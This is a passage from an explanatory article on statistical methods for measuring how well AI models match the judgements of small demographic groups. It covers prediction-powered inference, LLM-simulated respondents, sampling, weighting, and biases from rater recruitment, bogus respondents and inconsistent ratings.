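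Suppose the model in the example missed eight replies that raters called harmful and flagged three that raters did not consider harmful, so it was right about 78% of the 50 replies. The standard error is 6.9 points for the direct estimate and 6.5 for ordinary PPI. With the best weight, 0.56, the estimate is 39% and the standard error is 5.9 points. A direct estimate would need about 69 raters to be as precise, so the predictions add as much precision as about 19 more raters would.

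### Why the correction stays noisy in small groups

The correction depends on the group's own raters, so, like a direct estimate, it is imprecise when there are few of them. Its variance is roughly the variance of the prediction errors divided by the number of raters. With predictions of the same quality but only 20 raters, the standard error falls from 10.9 points to 9.3. With four raters, it falls from 24 to 21, which is still too large to be useful.

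Predictions don't help when they are the same for everyone in the group, which is common. Suppose a language model predicts a 70% chance that each Hispanic woman over 80 would answer "yes" to a single question. If half the raters say yes, the average error is −20 points, so PPI corrects the 70% to 50%, which is exactly the direct estimate. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) makes the general point that a prediction helps only if it rises and falls with people's answers. An AI evaluation has an advantage here over an opinion poll because its predictions can vary from prompt to prompt, even when the evaluator knows nothing more about the raters.

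The obvious remedy is to estimate one correction from all the raters and apply it to every group. Mozer works out what happens when researchers do this in an experiment with two treatment arms, and the algebra is the same for two groups of raters. If *δ* is the average human answer minus the average prediction in each group, then the estimated difference between group 1 and group 0 has a bias of

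$$\text{Bias} = \delta_0 - \delta_1$$

Suppose the predictions are 5 points too low for a large group and 20 points too low for a small one. The estimated difference between the groups will be off by 15 points, no matter how many raters the evaluator recruits. Correcting each group separately removes the bias but makes the estimates noisy again. Evaluators can compromise by shrinking each group's correction towards the average, but as usual with shrinkage, this hides the groups with the most unusual errors.

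Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use human answers from all the other tasks to learn a curve that converts the AI model's scores into likely human scores. They apply the curve to the predictions for the task of interest, then correct them using only that task's human answers. If the curve is wrong for this task, the estimate loses precision but does not become biased.

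They also prove that data from other groups can improve this method only if the relationship between predicted and human scores is nonlinear, for example if the AI model separates mild cases well but gives nearly the same score to all severe ones. Adding 10 points to every prediction raises the average prediction by 10 and lowers the average error by 10, so the estimate stays the same. Multiplying every prediction by a constant doesn't help either, because the weight in PPI++ already rescales the predictions.

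Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on answers from three AI models to 186 questions about the 2024 US election, to see whether a model's answer changed in substance when the user mentioned a race or a party. Each of the 72 tasks compared two versions of the prompt for one model. For each task, people rated the similarity of 40 pairs of answers, with five ratings per pair (14,400 in total), and GPT-5-mini scored all 186 pairs. The shared curve gave narrower 95% intervals than ordinary PPI, especially when the researchers used fewer of the human ratings.

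The researchers could not check whether those intervals contained the truth, because nobody had rated the other 146 pairs in each task. In a separate test that treated one language model's scores as the truth, the intervals were too narrow in small samples when the method used the same few ratings to estimate both the weight and the correction. Fixing the weight at 1, as the researchers did in the human study, improved coverage. So with 20 to 40 ratings, estimating the weight, which protects PPI++ against poor predictions, can make its intervals unreliable. The tasks were also pairs of prompts rather than groups of people, and the shared curve might work less well across groups that use a rating scale differently.

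### Choosing which people to ask

If an AI model predicts some groups better than others, an evaluator could recruit fewer raters from those groups and more from the rest. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) presents a version of this called perspective-driven inference. The method first collects ratings from randomly chosen people and uses them to train a machine-learning model that predicts the size of the AI model's error from a rater's age, gender, race and education. It then collects more ratings in batches, choosing people more often when the AI model's predicted error for them is large, and updates the error predictions after each batch. The final estimate for each group is a PPI estimate that weights people to correct for the uneven sampling.

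The researchers tested it on 1,000 ratings of how polite an email was and 1,000 of how offensive a Reddit comment was. They treated each full set as the truth, gave the method 200 of the ratings, and repeated this 20 times. The table compares PPI with random sampling and with the adaptive sampling just described, using predictions from GPT-5.2. The figures are average errors in percentage points.

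| Raters' age | Politeness, random | Politeness, adaptive | Offensiveness, random | Offensiveness, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 35–49 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 50 and over | 13.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Average | 6.4 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

Adaptive sampling helped the oldest group, which GPT-5.2 predicted worst, but it worsened the estimates for both younger groups and raised the average error. Mehrotra and colleagues present it as a way to improve results for specific groups rather than a better method overall. Even the oldest group's offensiveness estimate improved by only 0.4 points over 20 trials, which could easily be chance.

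The uneven weights, which add noise to every group's estimate, are a more likely cause of the younger groups' larger errors than having fewer ratings. On offensiveness, the 18–34 group's error tripled even though its share of the 200 ratings fell only from 87 to 85. The method can also reduce the number of ratings from a small group. On the same task, the average number from Black participants fell from 9.0 to 6.8.

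Correcting the predictions made a much bigger difference than the choice of sampling method. On offensiveness, the uncorrected predictions had average errors of 14 to 20 points, depending on the prompt, and their intervals contained the true value between 12% and 53% of the time. Both versions of PPI reached 95%. Telling the AI model to answer as a member of the group was the least consistent way to prompt it, and often the worst.

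Ye and Yoganarasimhan have a different rule for spending the budget. They studied how many people should answer each question in a survey, but the same rule could apply to groups. It measures how much variation in human answers remains after making the best use of the predictions. When the best weight lies between 0 and 1, this "rectification difficulty" is

$$A = \text{Var}(y)\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between human and predicted answers. The ideal number of respondents for question *q* is then

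$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

where *w* is the question's importance and *c* is the cost of each answer. A question with four times the difficulty gets twice as many respondents.

This differs from recruiting people where the AI model's errors are largest. If the model's ratings were exactly one point too high for every member of a group, its squared error would be large, but one rater would be enough to reveal and correct the error. Mehrotra and colleagues' method would send extra raters to this group, unlike Ye and Yoganarasimhan's rule.

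They tested the rule on 68 questions from a study of consumer and economic behaviour and 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. They estimated the difficulty of new questions, which had no human answers, using the wording of questions that people had already answered. The average squared error was 11.4% lower in the first dataset and 10.5% lower in the second than with equal sample sizes and no AI predictions. PPI++ alone accounted for only 3.6 and 1.5 percentage points of these reductions, and moving respondents to harder questions accounted for the rest. For 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133, the best weight on the AI predictions was zero.

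An evaluator who applies this rule to groups has to decide how much each group matters. If all groups have equal importance, difficulty and cost, the evaluator recruits the same number of raters from each, regardless of its population size. If importance is proportional to population size, a group with 1% of the population gets a tenth as many raters as a group with the other 99%. Higher recruitment costs for rare groups reduce their number of raters further.

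### How much precision the predictions add

The gains for ordinary surveys are modest. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied PPI to 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 health questions from the National Health Interview Survey. For the predictions, they used the demographic and economic characteristics of more than three million people in the American Community Survey. They report the gain as effective sample size:

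$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1-R^2}$$

where *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that the predictions explain. Predictions that explain 10% of the variation make a survey about 11% larger in effect.

Machine-learning models trained on earlier survey answers increased the effective sample size by about 10% to 12% for health and 7% for opinions. The best language models increased it by less than 3% for either. For a group with 20 raters, the largest of these average gains is equivalent to only two or three extra people. Evaluators often want to compare groups after adjusting for other characteristics, and gains for those comparisons were usually even smaller.

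Language models did better on questions with little past data. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers, close to the 0.46 for a model trained on 1,000 respondents. AI developers also often lack past data on how people judge a new kind of reply.

Wei and Zhu warn that corrections can be unstable in very small subgroups, and that predictions that are accurate across the whole sample may still be weak for a small group. PPI also doesn't correct for people the survey failed to reach. If the raters are unrepresentative, it corrects the predictions towards the raters' answers rather than the public's.

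### How well models simulate small groups

Using uncorrected predictions because there are only a handful of raters would require a language model that can account for how several characteristics combine. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that their eight models mostly could not do this.

Their test compares a model's errors for different groups. Suppose a model has one typical error when it simulates Black people and another when it simulates Republicans. If it uses both characteristics to simulate Black Republicans, its error for them should resemble the sum of those two errors. But in 75% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the model, one of the two errors alone was a better match than their sum. Because of noise, this would happen about 40% of the time for a model that combined the characteristics perfectly and 84% of the time for a model that always ignored one of them. With three characteristics,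 the sum of all three errors was the best match in only 8% to 10% of comparisons.

The models often dropped the characteristic that mattered more. They kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than it had the larger effect on real opinion, and religion 5 points less often, but kept gender 12.5 points more often. GPT-4o-mini was especially likely to ignore that someone was Black, Hispanic, Asian, Jewish or an atheist. Prompts asking the models to use both characteristics or to reason step by step did not help. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, behaved like the older ones, although GPT-5.5's overall errors were more than a third smaller than GPT-4o-mini's.

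A simple calculation with human data did far better. The researchers added the difference between Black people's answers and the national average to the difference between Republicans' answers and the national average, then used the sum to predict Black Republicans' answers. Across all pairs of characteristics, the average error was 6 points, compared with 24 for GPT-4o-mini. The calculation is close to MRP with no interactions in its regression, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend judging simulated respondents against MRP. An evaluator with enough Black raters and enough Republican raters may therefore not need a language model or many Black Republican raters. The 6-point error is an average, though, so the calculation may be less accurate for some pairs.

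Adding up GPT-4o-mini's own predictions for the two groups did not help, because those predictions were already inaccurate. Most of its error for small groups came from inaccurate predictions for large groups, for which human data are easier to get.

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* reports more favourable results for broad groups. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to predict answers to 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed about 60,000 people. They divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and whether they were white. In 77% of cases, asking the model directly for the percentage choosing each option was more accurate than having it answer 20 times as a member of the group, because the 20 answers were often identical.

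With direct questions, the average distance between predicted and real answers was 0.09 on the scaled Wasserstein measure. Sampling noise would produce about the same distance with 20 raters from an evenly divided group. Predictions of the average answer were worst for very conservative people, while race and gender made little difference. But the only racial categories were white and non-white, so the study cannot show whether the model would do as well for a group like Hispanic women over 80. The model may also have seen summaries of the survey in its training data, whereas it could not have seen judgements of a new chatbot's replies.

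### When a model can beat a human rater

*From Fallback to Frontline* makes the strongest case for trusting the predictions. The researchers asked people and several language models to estimate what percentage of a group would find each of 120 online comments toxic. At least 50 members of each target group had already judged whether each comment was toxic. For men, women and non-binary people, a single estimate from a GPT model was closer to the group's actual percentage than a single person's guess.

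It was also closer than the judgement of one actual member of the group. This is possible because one person's answer is a very noisy measure of a group's average. If *b* is the model's bias and *V* is the variance of its estimates, the model wins whenever

$$b^2 + V_{\text{model}} < V_{\text{group}}$$

where the right side is the variance of opinion within the group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as averaging the judgements of three to five women.

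That is a low standard, because when a group is evenly divided, the average of three to five yes-or-no answers typically misses the true percentage by 22 to 29 points. The comparison also applies to single comments, whereas an agreement score averages over many. If one woman judges each of the 120 comments, the random errors largely cancel, and the overall average is typically off by at most about 5 points. A language model that overestimates toxicity on most comments will still overestimate it after averaging, and running it more times won't correct this.

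The advantage also depended on the model, and some models did worse than people. Reasoning modes often increased the bias, because the models began applying their own definition of toxicity instead of estimating what a group thinks. On a second dataset, about chatbot safety, the tested model's errors grew as groups became more specific and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People were also better than most of the models at predicting which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently. The models were therefore most useful for broad groups with very few raters per comment, and least useful for the rare, specific groups that are hardest to recruit.

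### When the model under test supplies the predictions

Errors in the predictions can also hide an AI model's failures when an evaluator uses them to judge that model. Suppose a developer asks a chatbot to predict how members of a group would judge its own replies, and it predicts that 90% would agree with them when only 60% do. Without human answers, the developer would conclude that the chatbot represents this group very well. Its predictions and its replies may be poor for the same reason, such as a lack of text by members of the group in its training data.

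PPI can correct this if the group has its own random sample of raters. The raters' answers show that the predictions are 30 points too high on average, and subtracting that error brings the estimate back to about 60%. The predictions can come from any source, as long as the raters' answers have not influenced them. The corrected estimate is not biased in the chatbot's favour, but with 20 raters it is about as noisy as a direct estimate, so the developer gains little from such poor predictions.

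The correction fails if it is estimated mainly from other groups. Suppose the chatbot also predicts 90% agreement for the other groups, where the true figure is 80%. A shared correction of 10 points would put the small group at 80%, which is still 20 points too high. Shrinkage would still leave an error of about 17 points. With the weight of 0.17 that the Fay-Herriot model gave to 20 raters in the earlier example, the estimate would be about 77% (0.17 × 60 + 0.83 × 80). The group that the chatbot misjudges most would then look much like the others, which is the mistake the developer needed to rule out.

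Human answers also fail to correct the predictions properly if the raters are unusually fond of chatbots, or if the developer has already trained the chatbot on their answers. Such training makes the predictions more accurate for these raters than for other people, so the correction will be too small. The standard solution, which Mozer describes, is to train on some people's answers and use other people's to make the correction. The correction can also be wrong if the chatbot is updated, because the old version may have predicted the cases that people have judged while the new version predicted the rest. The correction then measures the old version's errors instead of the new version's.

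Using another company's model for the predictions avoids the most direct form of circularity, but that model may share some of the chatbot's errors. The eight models that Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested came from five organisations, and all tended to reduce combined identities to one characteristic. If the chatbot and the model predicting people's answers both fail to account for a group's religion, their answers will match, and the group will appear to agree with the chatbot.

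Using AI predictions only to decide how many raters to recruit from each group is safer. Ye and Yoganarasimhan show that mistakes in this decision make the estimates less precise but do not bias them, provided each group's final estimate is corrected using that group's own raters. A chatbot could still appear to predict a group well when it does not, leading the developer to recruit too few raters from that group. But the group's wide interval would show that its estimate was uncertain, provided there were enough raters for the intervals to be reliable.

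## Who the raters are, and how that biases results

A member of a small group has to get through five steps before their opinion counts in an evaluation. They must be able to join a platform, choose to join it, accept the task, pass any quality checks, and answer with care. A step can shut out a whole group. It can also remove people within a group according to what they think, and these losses multiply:

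$$\frac{p_{\text{raters}}}{1-p_{\text{raters}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times k_1k_2k_3k_4k_5$$

*p* is the share of the group that agrees with the AI model. Each step has its own *k*, and people who agree are *k* times as likely to get through that step as people who disagree. Suppose 60% of a group agrees and every *k* is 1.1. One step would raise the match rate to 62%, and five would raise it to 71%. Weighting can reduce this error only if the evaluator has recorded the characteristics behind it.

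### Who can join

Online platforms miss people without internet access and people in countries where they don't recruit. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose a score for how closely a sample's make-up matches the population's:

$$\text{GRI} = 1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

For each cell *i*, *p* is now the cell's share of the sample and *q* is its share of the population. The score is 1 minus the total variation distance between the sample and the population, so a score of 0.7 means that 30% of the sample would have to move to other cells to match the population.

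Hadfield and Konya applied the index to seven rounds of Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI that reaches roughly 1,000 people in 50 to 70 countries each round. The average score was 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but only 0.60 for country. For combinations of country, gender and age, the scores were between 0.33 and 0.36. There are 2,699 of these combinations, so no sample of 1,000 people could score much above 0.79. Global Dialogues achieved about 43% of the highest possible score.

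Reweighting such a sample makes its estimates much less precise. On average, the 1,075 respondents in a round gave about as much information about the world's population as 189 randomly chosen people. Uneven weights reduced the effective sample size by a factor of about three, and the rest of the loss came from respondents who did not match any cell in the population table. When the cells combined country with urban or rural residence, the effective sample averaged only about 96 people, because online surveys reach few rural residents. Even these figures do not account for cells with no respondents.

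The index is barely affected by whether any one small group is represented. If a group makes up 2% of the population and none of its members take part, the sample still scores 0.98 as long as everyone else is present in the right proportions.

The index also falls by the same amount whether a sample has too many or too few people from a group, although a shortage reduces precision much more. Suppose a group is 10% of the population but only 2% of a sample of 1,000. The index is 0.92, and reweighting leaves an effective sample of 754. If the group is 2% of the population and 10% of the sample, the index is the same but the effective sample is 934. Hadfield and Konya therefore recommend reporting both figures. The World Values Survey scores only 0.20 on country, gender and age because it covers fewer countries per round, but its much larger random samples give it an effective sample of about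 5,700.

Neither figure shows whether the raters in a demographic group are typical of that group. Even if a platform has the right proportion of rural Kenyans, their opinions about AI may differ from those of other rural Kenyans.

### Copying the ratings of under-represented groups

A developer who knows which groups have too few raters can correct the imbalance without recruiting more. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts poststratification to training data. Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) divides each group's share of the population by its share of the raters, then copies the group's ratings in proportion to the result.

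They tested it with simulated raters, based on real judgements of whether 3,000 tweets were offensive and whether they were hate speech. Half of the simulated population was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than average to object to a tweet, and the other half was more likely by the same margin. A representative pool had six tolerant and six strict raters per tweet. One biased pool had six tolerant and three strict raters, and another had nine tolerant and three strict.

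For the pool of six tolerant and three strict raters, PAIR includes each tolerant rater's judgement once and each strict rater's twice, so the two types count equally, as they do in the population.

Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the labels from each pool. For offensive language, the biased pools made its predicted probabilities less accurate, and the errors grew as the two types of rater differed more. PAIR reduced the errors to about the level seen with the representative pool. But the model's yes-or-no predictions were similarly accurate for every pool, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

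PAIR did not help with hate speech, and for part of the range the representative pool produced worse probabilities than the biased ones. Raters had applied the hate speech label in only about 17% of cases, and many tweets had almost no such labels, so making the tolerant raters more tolerant often changed nothing. PAIR improved the predicted probabilities for both tasks on tweets that had divided the original raters roughly evenly. Eckman and colleagues simulated each pool only once, so some of the differences may be chance.

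For an evaluator, copying ratings gives the same average as weighting them and adds no new opinions. PAIR doubles the influence of the three strict raters, even if they happen to be unusual. The weighted average of these nine people is about as precise as an unweighted average of eight people, but an analyst who treats the 12 rows as 12 people will report intervals that are too narrow.

The simulation was also designed so that the two types of rater explained the whole difference between the pools. Real evaluators have to guess which characteristics matter, and a comparison of two real samples suggests that the usual ones can leave most of the difference unexplained.

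### Who chooses to join

In late 2024, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked two samples of US adults the same questions. One had 1,099 people from Ipsos and other survey panels and closely matched the population on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The other had 1,510 people from Prolific, the paid-study website where HUMAINE also recruited its participants. This second sample used Prolific's "representative sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

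The Prolific sample matched the census on age and sex but differed in other ways:

| | Ipsos and other panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 18% | 8% |
| Did not finish high school | 10% | 0.7% |
| Not religious | 22% | 36% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| No experience with robots or AI | 48% | 16% |

In a Prolific sample of 2,000 with this make-up, only about 14 people would not have finished high school. Weighting could restore their share of the total, but the estimate for the group would still depend on those 14 people.

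The two samples' answers also differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items, even after the researchers weighted both samples to the census. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk from it, and 57% of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% in the other sample.

Both differences remained after the researchers controlled for demographics. Differences in characteristics such as age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. Adjusting for these characteristics would have widened the gap in perceived risk by about 40%, because Prolific users had characteristics that should have made them see more risk than the other sample.

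The two samples still disagreed after the adjustment, which is direct evidence that selection was not ignorable in at least one of them. If it had been ignorable in both, the adjusted results would have agreed.

Comparing Prolific users with members of the other panels can't show how far either sample was from the truth, because both groups had signed up to take surveys. Some members of the other panels may have agreed with statements without reading them, which could have raised their scores for concern and risk. But careless agreement should also have led them to claim more experience with AI, and they claimed much less than Prolific users did.

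If raters who worry less about AI also judge its answers more leniently, an evaluation on Prolific will overstate public approval. MRP could correct this only by adjusting for characteristics that explain the difference, and the AIMS researchers found none that reliably did. They estimated that the Ipsos sample cost roughly 40% to 50% more.

### Who accepts the task

Developers also collect ratings from their users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Any user can respond, but few do, and people with a complaint may be much more likely to do so.

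The number of clicks can't show how large this bias is. If a chatbot gives *n* replies and a share *q* of them satisfies the user, the expected numbers of clicks are

$$\text{up}=n\,q\,r_{\text{pos}},\qquad \text{down}=n\,(1-q)\,r_{\text{neg}}$$

where *r* is the share of satisfied or dissatisfied users who click. There are two counts but three unknowns. Suppose 1,000 replies receive 40 clicks of each kind. Half the users may have been satisfied, with 8% of both kinds clicking. Or 80% may have been satisfied, with 5% of them clicking and 20% of the others. Dividing one equation by the other gives

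$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{\text{up}}{\text{down}}\times\frac{r_{\text{neg}}}{r_{\text{pos}}}$$

so the answer depends on how much likelier dissatisfied users are to click. Collecting a hundred times as many clicks would measure the first ratio more precisely and reveal nothing about the second.

Weighting by group or topic doesn't solve the problem, because each cell has its own three unknowns. It can also create false differences between groups. Suppose 80% of each of two groups is satisfied, but dissatisfied people are twice as likely to click as satisfied ones in the first group and eight times as likely in the second. Thumbs-up would then be 67% of the first group's clicks and 33% of the second's.

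Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this with 10,232 chatbot replies in 18 topic clusters. They treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, and by those scores 62.5% of the replies were good. In the simulation, dissatisfied users were more likely to give feedback, by a factor that varied between topics up to a set maximum. The table shows the error, in percentage points, in the estimated share of good replies.

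| Maximum response ratio | Raw average | Weighting by topic with shrinkage | Multilevel model, weak priors on response rates | Multilevel model, outside knowledge of response rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18 | 13 | 24 | 4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36 | 26 | 33 | 8 |
| 30 to 1 | 43 | 33 | 36 | 13 |

Morandi and Viswanathan report in their abstract that the raw average was off by 25 to 43 points, but in their results it was off by only 2.5 points when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond. When one group was 10 times as likely to respond as the other, the four models with weak priors were off by 22 to 33 points. Weighting by topic was also badly overconfident. Its 95% intervals were typically about 6 points wide and missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

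The best model used outside knowledge that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. Its error stayed between 4 and 13 points, and its intervals contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but they were typically about 40 points wide. The model also did worse than the raw average when both groups were equally likely to respond, contrary to its assumption.

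The test probably overstates how well this method works, because the assumed 7% was exactly the average response rate that the researchers had built into the simulation. A developer would have to find that rate, and Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating it from the product's own feedback counts by assuming that about half the replies are good. But that assumption sets the response ratio in the equation above to exactly the value that gives *q* = 50%, so the resulting estimate would largely repeat the assumption. The developer needs information about response rates from another source, such as a randomly chosen set of users whom the developer pays to rate their conversations. The simulated cells were also topics, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work for groups of people.

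### Who passes the developer's screening

Developers who hire raters often test them first. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed what the makers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen had published about the people whose judgements helped train their models.

OpenAI and Anthropic described their raters in fair detail in early documents. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had used 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 53% were from Southeast Asia and 17% from the United States, 75% were under 35, and 90% had a degree. In the same year, Anthropic reported that all its raters were based in the United States, 68% were white, and more than 70% had a degree. It had selected the most prolific workers on one platform.

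OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. This selects people directly by their opinions. Suppose half the applicants from a small group share the researchers' view of what is offensive, and only they pass. Weighting can restore the group to its full share of the population, but every member left in the sample still agrees with the researchers about what is offensive. Anthropic said it did not filter workers by agreement.

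Developers disclosed much less about their raters in later documents. OpenAI gave no further information for GPT-4 or the later models in the review, which ends with GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic wrote in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside platforms manage its data workers. Google wrote that it considers diversity in gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects. Meta described its tests for Llama 2 in 2023, but not the number of raters or their demographics. Chalkidis found nothing on how raters were selected for Gemma or Qwen.

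Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) say in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that major developers virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022. They recommend that developers define the population they want to represent, set recruitment quotas, use several channels to reach under-represented groups, and publish each rater's judgements separately. Without this information, outsiders can't calculate weights or tell whether a group was missing, too small to measure, or represented only by people who had passed a test of agreement.

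### False answers

Some people on a platform don't try to answer truthfully. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) describes how small rewards encourage people to complete as many surveys as possible, as fast as possible. These "bogus respondents" make up 4% to 7% of respondents to opt-in polls in Pew's studies, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*.

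Bogus respondents distort estimates for young and Hispanic adults the most, because many claim to belong to these groups. In a 2023 test against known figures, Pew Research Center found that errors for these two groups were on average nearly twice as large as for adults in general. Bogus respondents may claim to be young or Hispanic to improve their chances of qualifying for a survey, since researchers want more people from these groups. Some may also be counted as Hispanic because surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity as a yes-or-no question, and bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything.

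WPXI reports that in one Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true figure is close to 0%. More seriously, 20% of people under 30 in a YouGov poll for *The Economist* agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the question on its own panel, which it recruits from random home addresses, the figure was 3%. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) uses this case to warn against relying on opt-in polls for young and Hispanic adults.

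Bogus raters distort the results for small groups most, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an evaluation has 1,900 honest raters and 100 bogus ones. A small group has 95 honest members, and half the bogus raters also claim to belong to it. If 60% of honest raters in every group agree with the AI model, but bogus raters press "agree" 90% of the time, the overall match rate will be 61.5%, close to the true 60%. The small group's match rate will be about 70%, because about a third of its supposed members are bogus. Weighting the group back to its population share will not change this figure, because it reduces the weight of honest and bogus members equally.

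Removing bogus raters is difficult. Pew Research Center tested three methods on an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults from November 2024:

- trap questions, which ask about very unlikely behaviour;
- Sentry, a commercial system that screens people before they start;
- matching people to a national file of voters.

Trap questions nearly eliminated the habit of saying yes to everything. Matching respondents to the voter file made this habit more common and increased the overall error, because it removed genuine respondents. People who have moved recently or never registered are probably harder to match, so this check could remove many genuine members of the groups that evaluators need most. Sentry and voter-file matching flagged far more people than trap questions did in every demographic group.

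Pew also warns that many ordinary attention checks miss bogus respondents and confuse real ones. An evaluator should therefore report how many people from each group failed each check, and compare each group's results with and without the people who failed.

Machine-written answers may be harder to catch. *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, from the US survey company SSRS, lists bots that use AI to fill in surveys as one source of bogus answers. A capable language model would probably not claim to operate a submarine, and it could answer consistently as a member of any group a study was looking for. The evaluator would then be comparing one AI model with another, and could mistake their similarity for agreement between the model being evaluated and a group of people. *Pew research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026)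 reports that random recruitment by post offers some protection, because people can't open several accounts.

### Inconsistent answers

Honest raters can also give unreliable answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of the kind developers use for RLHF, which trains a model on human judgements of its answers. In one, PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. When two prompts were essentially the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

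The researchers then divided the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They report that removing the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, about half that gap.

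The 18.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers drew samples of five raters, and a majority of five can easily change by chance on a contested prompt. Their detailed results list 17 prompts whose verdict changed when they used only the consistent half, but also 11 that changed when they used only the inconsistent half.

Their measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who distinguishes mild privacy questions from dangerous ones will seem less consistent than someone who rates them all as very harmful. Filtering on this measure could remove tolerant or discerning people along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a model trained on the remaining ratings.

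Demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in consistency among 97 of the raters, although a sample this small can't rule out modest effects. Weighting by those characteristics would therefore not correct for inconsistency.

Careless answers can still distort a comparison if they are more common in one group, for example because its members are reading in a second language. Suppose 80% of the people in each of two groups agree with an AI model, but one group guesses on 10% of the items and the other on 40%. Their answers will match the model's 77% and 68% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a few items for each rater. Evaluators can then check whether one group changes its answers more often before treating the 9-point gap as a difference of opinion.

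## What evaluations with real raters have found

### Safety ratings from 252 people

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, used multilevel regression to study which people considered a chatbot's replies unsafe, an early use of the method in chatbot evaluation. The 252 raters, in the United States and India, each judged about 400 of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something harmful. Each conversation had 60 to 104 raters. For each conversation, a rater answered 16 to 24 questions on subjects such as bias and misinformation, and a single "unsafe" answer made that person's overall rating unsafe.

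The main regression was

$$y^*_{ij}=\text{ethnicity}_i\times(\text{gender}_i+\text{age}_i+\text{education}_i+\text{phase}_{ij})+u_i+b_j$$

Thresholds convert the total, *y\**, into a rating of "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe". The term *u* is the effect of the individual rater, *b* is the effect of the conversation, and the phase is one of three rounds of data collection. The multiplication sign means that the effects of gender, age and education can differ between ethnic groups. The regression shrinks the rater and conversation effects, but it gives each demographic effect its own wide prior instead of a distribution shared with other groups. The estimates for a small ethnic group therefore draw little on data from the other groups. Homan and colleagues also did not poststratify, so their results describe these raters rather than a population.

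Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations did. East Asian women had 53.5% lower odds than White men of calling a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White men or women. A regression that only added the effects of ethnicity and gender could not have shown both patterns. The effect of age is unclear, because the paper's results section reports fewer "safe" ratings from older raters, but its discussion section reports more "unsafe" ratings from younger raters.

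The most striking results concern Indigenous raters, of whom there were only ten. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters rose by only 11 points. Among raters with no more than a high-school education, the odds of an "unsafe" rating were 3.12 times as high for Indigenous raters as for White ones. But the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so it includes both no difference and a very large one. Although the ten Indigenous raters supplied roughly 4,000 ratings, so few people are a poor guide to the views of the rest of the group.

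Allowing for combinations hardly improved the regression's predictions, which accounted for 60% of the variation in ratings with or without them. However, the test left out only one rating at a time, so each rater's strictness could already be estimated from their other ratings. This left little room for the combinations to help. Evaluators who want to estimate the views of people who did not take part should instead leave out all of a rater's ratings at once.

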